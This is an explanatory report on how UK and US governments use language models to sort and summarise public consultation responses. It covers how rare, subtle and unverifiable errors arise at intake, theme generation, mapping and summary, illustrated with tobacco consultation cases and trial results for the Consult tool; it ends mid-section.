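# Auditing AI summaries of public consultations for rare, subtle and unverifiable errors

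## How language models read public submissions

Before a government changes a benefit, a road rule or a food standard, it often publishes the proposal and invites anyone to comment. This is called a public consultation in Britain and notice and comment in American rulemaking. A large consultation can bring in a hundred thousand written answers or more. Officials in both countries now use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to sort some of those answers into themes, count the themes and sometimes summarise the text. Ministers and agency heads mostly see the result rather than the answers. Auditing such a summary means checking whether it represents what people wrote, preferably before anyone has acted on it.

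In this report, a response is one person's or organisation's free-text answer to one question, and a submission is everything one respondent sends. A theme is a short label for a point that respondents make, such as "cost to small shops".

### What a consultation is for

A consultation collects reasons, evidence and warnings, but it does not measure public opinion because respondents choose whether to take part. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) concludes from this that the share of responses mentioning a theme is not the share of the public that holds the view, and that a more common theme does not necessarily deserve more influence on the policy. The department's internal guidance therefore steers analysts towards phrases like "a dominant view was" and away from exact percentages.

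American agencies tell commenters the same thing more bluntly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says in its *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments* that "the comment process is not a vote." It adds that one well-supported comment often has more influence than a thousand form letters, the ready-made texts that associations and campaign groups give their members. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives nearly identical advice and says that it bases its decisions on reasoning and scientific evidence, not on majority opinion.

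The software mostly produces counts, which show roughly how many people raised a point but are a poor guide to the single submission from a fisherman or an engineer who has noticed that a clause will not work. Misreading that submission may do more damage than misreading a thousand form letters, yet the usual accuracy scores give every response the same weight.

### From submission to decision

The automated process copies the manual one. Human analysts read a subset of responses (the Department for Transport recommends 100 to 200), draw up a list of themes, train a team to use it, and then tick the themes that appear in each remaining response. In very large consultations they sometimes analyse only a sample.

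Two British tools automate most of the work of reading public submissions. The Incubator for AI, a technical team inside the UK government, built Consult. The Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, jointly developed the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT). CAT's first version runs on Google's Gemini models. Consult used OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2025, according to *Consult*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's entry for the tool in the government's public register of algorithms.

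During intake, staff gather the submissions, extract text from attachments, record who sent what, and group duplicates so that a form letter does not outweigh the other responses. Campaign responses may need separate handling. When the Incubator for AI worked on a benefits consultation called Pathways to Work, it mapped responses from a third-party campaign website separately from the main set because the website had asked three questions of its own.

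A model now draws up the list of themes. In the pipeline that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes, Consult first adds background on the policy to the short consultation question. It then labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal and batches the responses by label. The model extracts themes from each batch, merges overlapping ones into a shorter master list and rewords them in neutral language. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the list might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

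CAT gets variety by repetition. It calls the model several times, each call standing in for a separate "analyst" that receives the same responses in a different random order, and another set of calls merges the resulting themes. CAT also looks for what its makers call golden insights, meaning rare themes that only a few respondents mention but that could matter a good deal to the policy. For each theme, users can read the model's explanation of why it created or merged it. (An explanation of this kind is more generated text. It helps a reviewer to find a bad merge, but it does not prove that the merge was sound.)

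**Human sign-off.** Officials then edit the list of themes. With Consult, the policy team receives a long list and adds, rewords or deletes themes. Under CAT's procedure, reviewers also read a random sample of the responses alongside the proposed themes, which took one to five hours per hundred responses in the pilots. They may split a theme, merge two, add one that the model missed, or remove one that they consider unimportant for policy. Sign-off is therefore a decision about substance as well as a quality check, because a removed theme will not appear in any later count.

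**Theme mapping.** Once the list of themes is fixed, the model goes back to every response and assigns it one theme, several or none. Consult attaches a reason to each assignment. CAT runs several models and assigns a theme only where a majority of them agree. Whether and how much people check the results depends on how the process is designed. For Pathways to Work, reviewers checked and corrected the mapping of a large sample of responses. The Department for Transport treats a formal review of mapping as optional, arguing that scarce staff time is better used to check the list of themes and read responses for the final report. It accepts that this will leave some mapping errors.

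The software counts the responses assigned to each theme and shows the totals on a dashboard, from which officials can usually click through to the original text. CAT puts a confidence interval around each total. It draws 1,000 random resamples from the analysed responses, recalculates the theme's frequency in each, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The interval shows how much the total might have differed if a different but comparable set of people had responded. It does not account for misreading, so if the models misread a phrase the same way every time, the interval will be narrow but centred on the wrong number.

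**Summary and decision.** With both British tools, people write the report and are supposed to read responses and choose quotations as they do so. American practice varies more. Erickson's April 2026 talk, *AI and Public Comment*, drew on 26 interviews about comment processing in state and federal agencies. Some staff paste comments into a chatbot and ask for a summary or a list of themes. Some use commercial comment software that writes a summary of each submission. One interviewee uses AI only as "kind of like an indexing tool" that shows which letters to open. A minister or agency head then makes the decision and is responsible for it, whatever the software did.

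### How widely governments use these tools

The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), though the team's web page gives a figure of about 500. Some draw more than 100,000 responses. Manual analysis is slow and expensive. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* estimates that it costs up to £100,000 for one consultation and about £20 million a year in total.

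Consult has so far supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, part of its roadmap for digital services. That is a small share of the total, and the main limit seems to be capacity. The UK government's *Consult* (2026), a sign-up page from July, directs interested teams to a waitlist, and in early September the Incubator for AI was still turning away new consultations while it tested the tool on a few live ones. The government plans to offer Consult to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. CAT serves one department, which holds about 55 consultations a year. By December 2025, CAT had processed 200,000 responses totalling more than eight million words, or about 40 words each.

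The best-known case so far is the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that, according to the government, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours on checks. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts cannot have read everything. In the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, officials credited the tool with helping to speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator.

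American agencies write thousands of rules and receive millions of comments a year, but no comparable central figure for their use of AI has appeared. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative model to judge whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The US Department of Transportation uses AI agents, models that carry out a chain of steps by themselves, to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Erickson found that agency staff hope to save time and consider the public's views better, but worry about accuracy and how long it takes to verify the software's output.

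A single summary can affect many people. Pathways to Work concerned reforms to Britain's health and disability benefits and employment support, and the Department for Work and Pensions had to decide whether to let Consult analyse all the responses. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods a shop must stock to accept SNAP, the federal food-assistance benefit. The rule affected about 260,000 retailers and 47 million beneficiaries, so the study had one comment for roughly every 37,000 beneficiaries. The rule dates from 2016 and the researchers ran their models on the comments years later; nobody has claimed that AI shaped the original decision. But an agency that used a language model to process such comments today would base a decision of that size on how the model organised a few hundred pages of text.

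### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

Evaluators score a model's theme mapping by comparing it with a reference coding, the themes that human readers assigned to the same responses. The Incubator for AI concedes in a footnote that the reviewer's label is not necessarily the correct one.

Precision is the share of the model's themes that are right. Recall is the share of the right themes that the model assigned. Suppose that the model gives a response themes A and B, and the reviewer gives it A, B and C. Both of the model's themes are right, so precision is 1. It found two themes out of three, so recall is 0.67. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

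F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.67 / 1.67 = 0.8

Evaluators of both British tools calculate F1 for each response and then average the scores, which stops long responses with many themes from dominating the result. But the average can hide the complete loss of a rare theme. For example, a model might map everything perfectly except for one theme, which it never assigns. If that theme occurs in 2% of responses, always alongside two others, those responses score 0.8 and the rest score 1. The average is then 0.996, even though the record omits a point that the public made.

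Raw agreement, the share of yes-or-no decisions on which model and reviewer match, can also be high when the model misses a theme entirely. If the reviewer finds a theme in 20 of 1,000 responses and the model finds it in none, they still agree on the other 980, so raw agreement for that theme is 98%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

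Here the model labels the theme "absent" in every response and the reviewer does so in 98% of them, so they would agree on 98% of responses by chance. Their observed agreement is also 98%, so kappa is 0. That score is fair because the model's labels don't distinguish responses that contain the theme from those that don't.

If the model finds 10 of the 20 mentions and makes no false assignments, raw agreement rises to 99% and kappa to about 0.66. The Department for Transport quotes a scale on which 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement, yet this model has missed half of the people who made the point. The department also reports the opposite criticism, that kappa penalises coders too heavily when a theme is rare, and the usual advice is to report raw agreement alongside it. Neither figure can replace recall for a rare theme, and an evaluator who pools all themes into one score will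 not see the problem.

### Audits, and three kinds of error that are hard to find

An audit is a check of whether a summary represents the submissions. The checker must record the findings and be free to conclude that the summary is unfit for use. An official who corrects a few wrong themes on a screen improves the data, but that alone is not an audit. The Pathways to Work evaluation meets part of this definition. The Incubator for AI published its methods and figures, and the evaluation was meant to help the department decide whether to use the tool. But the team was testing its own product, and it tested the mapping of themes, not the report that officials would write from them.

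Many errors are easy to catch. If the model files complaints about cost under "road safety" in one of every ten responses, someone who reads a small sample will notice. Three other kinds of error are harder to catch. Suppose, for example, that a transport ministry proposes that disabled people be able to renew their parking permits only online, and 40,000 people respond.

A **rare error** occurs in so few responses that a sample of ordinary size will probably miss it. A hospice nurse writes, "Most of our patients die within six weeks of applying, and your new identity check takes eight." Two other respondents make the same point. The model files all three under "slow processing", with thousands of complaints about queues. Anyone who read the nurse's response would spot the mistake at once, but hardly anyone will read it. CAT's golden insights are meant for such cases, but they help only if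 the model picks these three responses out of 40,000. Other checks exclude rare points by design. When the Incubator for AI tested whether reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes, it excluded every theme with fewer than 5% of the responses to a question, because small changes in such themes cause misleadingly large jumps in rank and, in its view, affect the overall interpretation less. That threshold is reasonable for a ranking, but in the parking consultation it would exclude any theme raised by fewer than 2,000 people.

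A **subtle error** is too small to tell apart from ordinary disagreement between careful readers. Suppose someone writes, "Fine by me, so long as there's still a person on the phone," and the model labels this only as "supports online renewal". One careful reader would add "keep the telephone service". Another would say the comment doesn't support the proposal at all, since the proposal abolishes the telephone service. Because readers often disagree over such comments, a checker has no good reason to call the model wrong. One such error does little harm, but if 6,000 people attach a condition like this and the model drops it nearly every time, the summary will count thousands of people as supporters of a plan they would reject.

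An **unverifiable error** is a suspected misrepresentation for which no agreed correct reading exists. For example, a response might say only, "Just do what you did with the bus passes." The ministry had moved bus passes online two years earlier, then brought back the paper form after protests. The writer may be praising either decision. The model records the response as support, and an official suspects that this is wrong but cannot show it or ask the writer, because the response is anonymous. Real comments pose the same difficulty, often because one text makes several arguments and the form has room for only one main point. Najera and colleagues argue that when experts validate a model on a small sample of such comments, they are often choosing among plausible readings, with no stable truth to verify against. Even if a second expert agreed with the official about the bus passes, the ministry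 would still not know what the writer meant.

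## Where errors enter between a submission and the final summary

Errors can enter at intake, theme generation, theme mapping or the written summary, and each step works from the output of the one before. The people who check themes never see a response that staff discarded at intake, and the people who check counts never see a theme that is missing from the list. Early errors therefore tend to be the hardest to see later, even if they would have been easy to see at the time.

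### Intake

In October 2023 the UK government consulted the public on a plan to permanently ban tobacco sales to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 and to set new limits on vapes. The questionnaire had 71 questions, according to *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of how the tobacco and nicotine industries argued against the plan. The consultation was open for eight weeks and drew 118,756 responses. Officials at the Department of Health and Social Care then excluded 90,835 of them, about 76%, as coming from bots, programs that fill in forms automatically. That left 27,921 responses, 896 of them from organisations.

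The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) briefly describes how officials recognised the bots. The data did not fit the path a person would take when filling in the questionnaire by hand. Many responses were copies of one another, and they arrived at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Apart from the copying, these clues concern how the responses arrived, not what they contained.

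Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath returned to the case in 2026 in the journal *Tobacco Control*. According to Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026), they found that 79.6% of the valid respondents supported restrictions on disposable vapes. The bots opposed them almost to the last one. All but two picked the same multiple-choice option, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*. If officials had kept everything, support would have come out at no more than about 19%. (Even if every valid respondent answered that question, some 22,200 supporters would have been set against a total of 118,756.)

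The published evidence doesn't show that the bots used AI, although most press reports called them "AI bots". The government wrote of "automated programmes". *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) reproduces a passage from a newspaper report in which Maani and Gilmore called the episode "large-scale, automated interference". TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka botları İngiltere'deki elektronik sigara yasağı anketini manipüle etmeye çalıştı* reports that the bot responses consisted entirely of multiple-choice answers, which is hard to reconcile with IBTimes UK's mention of "heavily duplicated wording". A short script can tick the same box 90,000 times without a language model. Whoever ran the bots may have used AI to write the script, but nobody has shown that or established who they were. Maani and Gilmore thought that the scale and consistency pointed to a coordinated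 campaign and noted that tobacco companies had swamped consultations before.

The word affects how reassuring the outcome is. A spokesperson for the department said that its controls "worked effectively in this case", which seems right. But they stopped a crude attempt, which is little evidence that they would stop a program that writes 90,000 different letters, sends them slowly from many addresses and clicks through the form as a person would.

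This case also shows why the theme analysis can't make up for a weak filter. The bots wrote no free text, so a model had nothing from them to sort into themes. If they had got through, a checker could have read every theme and quotation and found nothing wrong, even though the headline percentage was badly off. The evidence of the bots was in the arrival records. A department that exports the answers to a spreadsheet and discards those records loses most of its chance of finding the problem later.

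The figure of 90,835 includes only the automated responses that officials caught. Some of the remaining 27,921 could also be automated, but it is impossible to tell how many from the published figures. Maani and Gilmore warned that consultations with fewer resources for screening may be at greater risk.

In a more awkward case in 2026, real people sent the European Commission text that a company's software had written for them. The Commission had asked for views on tighter tobacco rules and received about 88,000 contributions in a month; similar exercises usually attract fewer than 1,000. Dutch News' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026) describes how Philip Morris, the tobacco company, had put up posters in tobacco shops with a code to scan. The code led to a tool that asked a few multiple-choice questions and offered to write a first-person text, which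 the user could send to the Commission.

Two Dutch broadcasters, NOS and Pointer, ran about 65,000 of the responses to the European tobacco consultation through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), by the French campaign group National Committee Against Smoking, reports that Pangram flagged 22,500 of them, or 35%, as AI-written. Dutch News puts the share at about 30%. The campaign group also reports that the AI tool used to write responses offered users eleven "important aspects" to choose from, only one of which favoured stricter rules. According to the group, 50 or more of the texts also contained objections to regulation that the sender never picked and the software put in by itself.

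Those 50 or more responses are hard to classify because real people sent them, presumably willingly, but they contain arguments the senders did not choose. A bot filter has no ground for removing them, and a model could summarise one perfectly and still misreport the sender's views. Some senders may have read the added argument and agreed with it, while others may not have read it at all. The text looks the same either way, so an auditor cannot verify the error from the submission alone.

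An AI detector doesn't settle the matter either. As the campaign group itself points out, the total includes both companies spreading prepared arguments and individuals using a chatbot to help write their own contributions. Someone who writes poorly in the language of the consultation may well prefer to use a chatbot. A rule that discards everything the detector flags would remove that person's submission along with the campaign's.

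A filter for fake submissions can also remove real people, and officials have discarded genuine respondents on purpose before. The Register (2016), in a report openly hostile to the campaign, described how the EU threw out thousands of responses to a copyright consultation because they came through a form written by OpenMedia, a Canadian campaign group. Some 75,000 people had used the form. According to The Register, the campaign had frightened them with a false claim about the proposal. That may be true, but they were still real respondents. An agency can sensibly count identical letters as one argument, but if it treats their senders as fake, the summary should report that as a separate decision.

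Similar arguments are weaker evidence of coordination than identical ones. After a consultation on taxing nicotine products drew 18,480 responses, an opinion piece in The Critic argued that the repeated points were "fairly obvious arguments for normal people to make". That argument is sound, because if a tax raises the price of a product, thousands of people will complain without anyone coordinating them. The writer also thought that a professional bot operation would have produced far more responses, but this argument is weak, since a careful operator would keep the volume down.

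Accidental removals are harder to find. The vaping filter relied partly on many responses coming from few addresses, and everyone in a library, a university hall or a care home may share one. The filter's other clues make a mistake less likely, but if officials had wrongly excluded one response in a thousand, about 91 people's responses would have been lost. Auditors would ordinarily miss these errors because they sample only the responses that remain, so they would need to sample the excluded ones as well.

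Outsiders could not check the excluded responses here. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)* describes them as "suspected bots", a more cautious phrase than the government's "unambiguously identified". *The tobacco industry at the health–environment nexus*, a study of industry arguments about disposable vapes, reports that the responses were not publicly available. It had to rely on copies from 13 named organisations, which a journalist had obtained under freedom of information law. The journalist had asked for so few because a larger request might have been refused on grounds of cost.

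Grouping duplicates can also remove what people said, but more subtly. Suppose a campaign supplies a letter about the online parking permits from the earlier example, and one supporter adds two sentences about the day centre she runs, where nobody has an email address. Software that groups near-identical letters may treat hers as another copy of the campaign letter and drop her addition. Careful readers could disagree about whether she sent a form letter or a new argument, but they wouldn't have to decide if the software kept such additions separately.

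Text can also be lost before it reaches the model. In the vaping consultation, 148 organisations and professionals sent further evidence as attachments. They made up about 0.5% of the valid responses, so a random sample of 200 would contain roughly one of them. But these are the submissions most likely to contain a table of test results or a legal objection. If one arrives as a scanned image and the software extracts no text from it, the model receives an empty or very short response. Comparing the number of files received with the number that yielded readable text would reveal the loss, and processing the file again would fix it, but nothing later in the process would prompt anyone to make that comparison.

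The same applies to the record of who sent each response. The vaping form required respondents to declare any links to the tobacco industry, because an international treaty obliges the UK to protect health policy from the industry's interests. The government's report includes the 307 respondents who declared links, but officials did not consider their views when deciding the policy. If the software had dropped the column containing these declarations, the department would have weighed the responses wrongly, even with the full text of every response. The form did not ask directly about links to the vaping industry, so no later analysis could reliably separate those respondents.

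### Theme generation

Theme generation determines which points the software can count. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* reports that the Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, which received more than 2,000 responses about how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. If experts had approved a list of themes that left out a point some respondents made, that point would have been missing from every later count, however accurately the model sorted the responses.

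If the theme list lacks a point that someone makes, the model may leave the response without a theme or put it under the nearest available label, depending on how strictly it matches. Unassigned responses are useful because someone can read them to look for missing themes, which takes little effort. A mislabelled response won't be among them. For example, the model put the hospice nurse's warning about dying patients under "slow processing". Many people also make two points in one answer. If the list contains only one of them, the response gets a theme and looks complete, and reading the unassigned responses will not reveal the other point.

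The problem predates language models. For individuals' free-text answers to the vaping consultation, the health department used topic modelling, a statistical technique that groups texts according to the words they share. For each of the form's 27 free-text boxes, at least two officials looked at the groups of words and a sample of representative quotations, then named the themes. Staff coded the organisations' answers by hand. Having two officials name the themes is a reasonable safeguard against a silly label, but representative quotations are typical by definition, so an official could read all of them carefully and never see an unusual remark that didn't belong in its group.

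Even when a theme is on the list, it can be too broad to show what people said. The government listed "government overreach" as a main theme among respondents who opposed the tobacco ban. Its explanation of the label covers the complaint that the state is trying to control people's lives, the principle that adults should make informed choices, and the prediction that the ban would spread to other unhealthy products. A minister could answer the prediction by promising not to extend the law, but that promise would not address the principle. A single count for the whole theme cannot show how many respondents the promise would satisfy.

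The same report handled another group of objections better. It listed separately the respondents who asked to exempt shisha from the ban because of its cultural importance to certain groups, and those who asked to exempt cigars and heated tobacco because they thought these less harmful. A merged theme called "exempt some products" would have been accurate for all of them, but it would have removed the reason to examine how the law affects particular communities. An auditor will often struggle to call a merger wrong, because readers can reasonably disagree about where to split a theme and different models produce different lists from the same comments. A better test is whether the two groups would want different things from the policy.

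Officials can add missing themes at sign-off if they notice the gaps. They won't find them by reading the proposed themes, since a list of thirty sensible themes looks much the same with or without a thirty-first. They have to read responses, or know the subject well enough to ask why nobody seems to have mentioned hospices, for example. After sign-off, adding a theme and running the mapping again is still technically easy, and costs a few hundred pounds at the prices reported for the water review. But by then everyone is working from the list, and themes missing from it are also missing from the mapping.

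### Theme mapping

Once the list of themes is fixed, the model can still miss a theme in a response or add one that isn't there. These errors may cancel out in the total. If 400 people mention fraud, and the model misses 100 of them but wrongly adds the theme to 100 others, the dashboard still shows 400, even though a quarter of the responses counted don't mention fraud. That might not matter much for ranking themes, but it matters if an official clicks on the theme to learn what kind of fraud people fear, or quotes one of the 100 responses that were wrongly included.

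For rare themes the errors usually don't cancel, because far more responses lack the theme than contain it. If a theme occurs in 40 of 40,000 responses, and the model finds all 40 but also wrongly adds the theme to 0.5% of the rest, it creates about 200 false entries. The dashboard then shows about 240 responses under the theme, and five out of six don't belong there. A reviewer who opens the theme will notice this within minutes, but if they delete the theme as rubbish, the 40 real mentions are lost too.

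Some misreadings come from the consultation form rather than the model. The vaping consultation asked whether shops' warning notices would need to change when the new law took effect, and 71.8% of those who answered agreed. Some of them explained in the text box that they opposed the law and agreed only that it would require new notices. The government's report rightly gives this its own sentence. A model that labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing before it looks for themes could easily record these people as supporters of the policy. Each label would be defensible, since they did tick "agree", but a reader who saw only the totals would misunderstand what they wanted.

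People also answer the wrong question. When asked about warning notices, many who disagreed simply repeated their objection to the tobacco ban. In any long form, others will write "see my answer above". A person with the whole submission open would look up the earlier answer, but software that processes one question at a time has nothing to map from such a remark. Linking the remark to the earlier answer requires keeping the respondent's identifier attached to every answer, so that someone can reassemble the submission.

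Irony can also cause a model to misclassify a response. If someone writes about the online parking permits, "Wonderful, another website for my mother to shout at," most human readers would hear a complaint. A model may too, but if it takes "wonderful" literally, it will count the writer as a supporter. Anyone who reads the original response can correct that error. But "Another triumph, as ever", like the remark about the bus passes, can be read in opposite ways, so it should be labelled "unclear". If the mapping scheme allows only support or opposition, the data will show a definite position, which may be false, and no sign that the remark was ambiguous.

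Answers in languages other than English are harder to check. If the model misreads an idiom in a Welsh or Polish response, a reviewer who knows only English can't catch the mistake by comparing the theme with the original. A machine translation may not help, especially if the same model produces it, because it can repeat the misreading in fluent English and make the wrong theme look right. Departments can address this by having someone who reads the language check a separate sample of these responses, since there may be only a few dozen and a sample drawn from the whole consultation will contain hardly any.

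Mapping generally leaves the best evidence of errors, because the database keeps each response next to its themes. A reviewer can correct one response's themes without changing the rest. But if a model drops the condition about the telephone service from one answer, it has probably dropped it from thousands. A reviewer who finds ten such cases in a sample and corrects only those leaves the total almost as wrong as before. To correct the error throughout, someone has to change the theme's description or the model's instructions and map every response again.

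### The written summary

Even if every count is correct, the person or model writing the summary may drop a condition, change "a few" to "many", or omit a warning in favour of a more popular complaint. Readers of the summary often can't detect these changes. In the government's vaping report, the tick-box results come with percentages, but the reasons people gave for and against raising the age of sale appear as lists of "main themes" without numbers. A reader can learn that opponents feared a larger illicit market, but not whether 300 or 3,000 of them mentioned it.

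An early trial of AI summaries went badly. In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's corporate regulator, tested Llama 2, an open model that Meta had released the year before, on five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consulting firms. Assessors who did not know which summaries were the model's gave them 47% of the available points, against 81% for summaries written by staff. They found that the model missed nuance and context. Five documents are a small basis for any conclusion, and the model is long obsolete. It could take in only about 3,000 words at once, too few for a long submission. Later models can read hundreds of submissions together, so the concern now is whose views a model leaves out when it condenses a thousand short submissions, rather than whether it can follow a single long document.

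Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, studied that question on a much larger scale. They surveyed 3,000 Americans on ten questions, with 300 people answering each. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, then wrote 750 summaries from sets of these answers.

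Another 4,500 people judged the summaries, with six judges for each. Every judge first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. Judges also compared the summary with a second one. The researchers call the whole collection of opinions and ratings DeliberationBank.

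Asking people whether a summary represents their own view is a sensible test, and better than asking an expert to guess. But the judges' opinions were not among those the models summarised, so a judge might have felt unrepresented either because the model omitted an opinion from its input or because nobody in the input had expressed that opinion. An auditor needs to know which, because only the omission is an error in the summary.

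Human judges are too slow and expensive to rate every summary against every opinion, so the researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to imitate them. It takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the four ratings. The researchers trained it on 3,600 of the human judgements and tested it on the other 900. Its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.48 with the human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The best general-purpose model in that comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20.

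That's a clear improvement, but the result is still modest. For representativeness, the rating that matters most here, the correlation was about 0.50, so the judge model accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. That may be good enough for comparing averages over thousands of opinions, but not for determining whether a summary has covered a particular respondent's point. The researchers also checked whether the judge model ranked the five summarising models in the same order as people did. The rank correlation on representativeness was 0.60, but with only five models, a random order would do at least that well about one time in six.

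Zhu and colleagues used this judge to score 18 models. The averages ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, so using a better model improved the score only slightly. Scores rose as the number of opinions in the input grew from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off, but a large consultation may have a thousand times as many opinions.

To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model represented the views of those who said yes less well than the other participants' views. The gap was as large as 0.08 on a question about tariffs, or about two-thirds of a point on the judges' five-point scale, and around 0.02 on the open question about AI. The researchers suggest that the tariff gap was wider because fewer people held minority views on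 that question, which made them easier to overlook.

They then repeated the analysis on all ten original questions, using software to pick out opinions that were unlike the rest. The average gap was about 0.036, some 34 times the gap between groups chosen at random, and it hardly varied from one model to another. All the summaries may neglect unusual opinions, or the judge model may give low scores to unusual text whatever the summary contains. The comparison with random groups can't rule out the second explanation. The result from self-described minorities doesn't rely on odd wording, although some people will have misjudged how common their opinion was.

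A lower score for minority views is not always an error, because any short summary of a thousand opinions has to give less space to a view that thirty people hold. But a checker needs to know whether a summary left that view out or mentioned it in half a sentence, and an average gap in scores doesn't show which.

Zhu and colleagues also state in their abstract and introduction that the order of the opinions biases the summaries, but their appendix suggests otherwise. They had two models summarise lists of 500 and 1,000 comments on two topics, then plotted how well each summary represented the comments at each position in the list. They found no consistent rise or fall and concluded that position was not a major source of bias in their setting. The appendix is the better evidence because it describes an actual test. However, the test doesn't rule out that a reshuffled list might produce a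 different summary, even if neither the beginning nor the end has a steady advantage. Running the model several times on shuffled responses, as CAT does when it generates themes, is a simple safeguard against that.

The study's opinions came from paid participants who answered a single question, with no attachments, campaigns or legal arguments, and its newest models date from the summer of 2025. Its set-up is also closer to the chatbot summaries that Erickson's interviewees described than to the British reports, where a checker can go through a table of themes to find any that the summary leaves out. If there is no such table, the checker has to compare the summary with the comments themselves, which nobody had time to read.

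### The errors by step and kind

The three kinds overlap in practice, and many errors are common and obvious enough to fall outside all of them. The table below lists the errors that are hard to find and what someone would need to correct them.

| Step | Rare | Subtle | Unverifiable | What a repair requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | A bot filter removes a real person; a scanned attachment yields no text | Software folds a form letter with a personal addition into the campaign | A real person sends arguments that a company's tool added | Original files, arrival records and the excluded responses |
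| Theme generation | A point that three people made never reaches the list | One broad theme covers groups that want different things | Several lists fit the same vague comments equally well | Reading responses, changing the list and mapping everything again |
| Theme mapping | A model misreads an idiom in one of a few foreign-language responses | A model drops the condition from thousands of supportive answers | A model records a possibly ironic remark as support | The full submission, and a new run if the mistake follows a pattern |
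| Written summary | The writer leaves out one engineer's warning | Minority views get thinner coverage than the rest | Readers disagree about how much space a minority view deserved | The table of themes and the original text, before the decision |

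## What comparisons with human reviewers have measured

The Incubator for AI has compared Consult's theme mapping with human judgement on three live exercises: a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, the Independent Water Commission's call for evidence, and Pathways to Work. Based on the results, the UK government says Consult is at least as accurate as people.

In all three trials, reviewers saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked, and added or removed ticks where they disagreed. This is called assisted review. In a blind review, people assign the themes without seeing the model's answer.

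### The three trials

In the Scottish trial, six policy experts divided the responses from about 2,000 submissions among themselves, so only one expert read each response. They left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and the average F1 score was 0.76. DSIT, the government's science and technology department, told the press that such a score is "widely considered 'good'". The Incubator for AI, however, wrote that there is no set definition of a good score. Its sources for the word "good" were web explainers, which variously set the threshold at 0.7, at 0.8 or lower.

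A comparison with people is more useful than a general threshold, but the Scottish trial had no second reader to provide a human benchmark. The Incubator for AI instead used a figure from an earlier, unpublished evaluation in which two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other. Consult scored slightly lower than this on its first live trial. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (0.75 to 0.77 for Consult, 0.78 to 0.83 for the reviewers), but the two scores come from different consultations, so the gap is only weak evidence that Consult does worse than people.

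The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 responses in its *Final Summary of Responses*, of which 48,345 (96%) came through campaigns run by groups such as Organise and Surfers Against Sewage. The Commission's staff used Consult on open-text answers that followed the official questionnaire, and added campaign answers where the questions matched. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from regulators, water companies and charities. This was sensible, because counting themes is least useful for long technical submissions.

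Two groups of reviewers checked a sample of the water responses. The UK government reports that Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

Pathways to Work was much the largest trial. Its 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to 17 open questions. (The number of people behind those answers was much smaller, since one person could answer all 17.) The work had two phases:

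- In the double review, two reviewers independently checked the same 1,000 answers to each question, 17,000 in all.
- In the single review, one reviewer checked each of up to 5,000 answers per question, 70,738 in all.

Between the phases, policy experts gave further feedback on the themes. Consult scored 0.816 against a reviewer in the single review, and the two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other in the double review. Because the team had drawn up the themes before the consultation closed, it later checked another 200 answers per question to see whether the themes fitted late submissions less well. They did not, and Consult scored 0.849 in this check.

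| Exercise | Consult against a reviewer (F1) | Reviewer against reviewer (F1) | Consult's themes left unchanged | Two reviewers chose identical themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 0.76 | Not measured (0.81 in an earlier exercise) | 60% | Not measured (62% in an earlier exercise) |
| Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | 64% to 69% | 55% |
| Pathways to Work | 0.816 (single review) | 0.710 (double review) | 73% | 65% |

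### From agreement to accuracy

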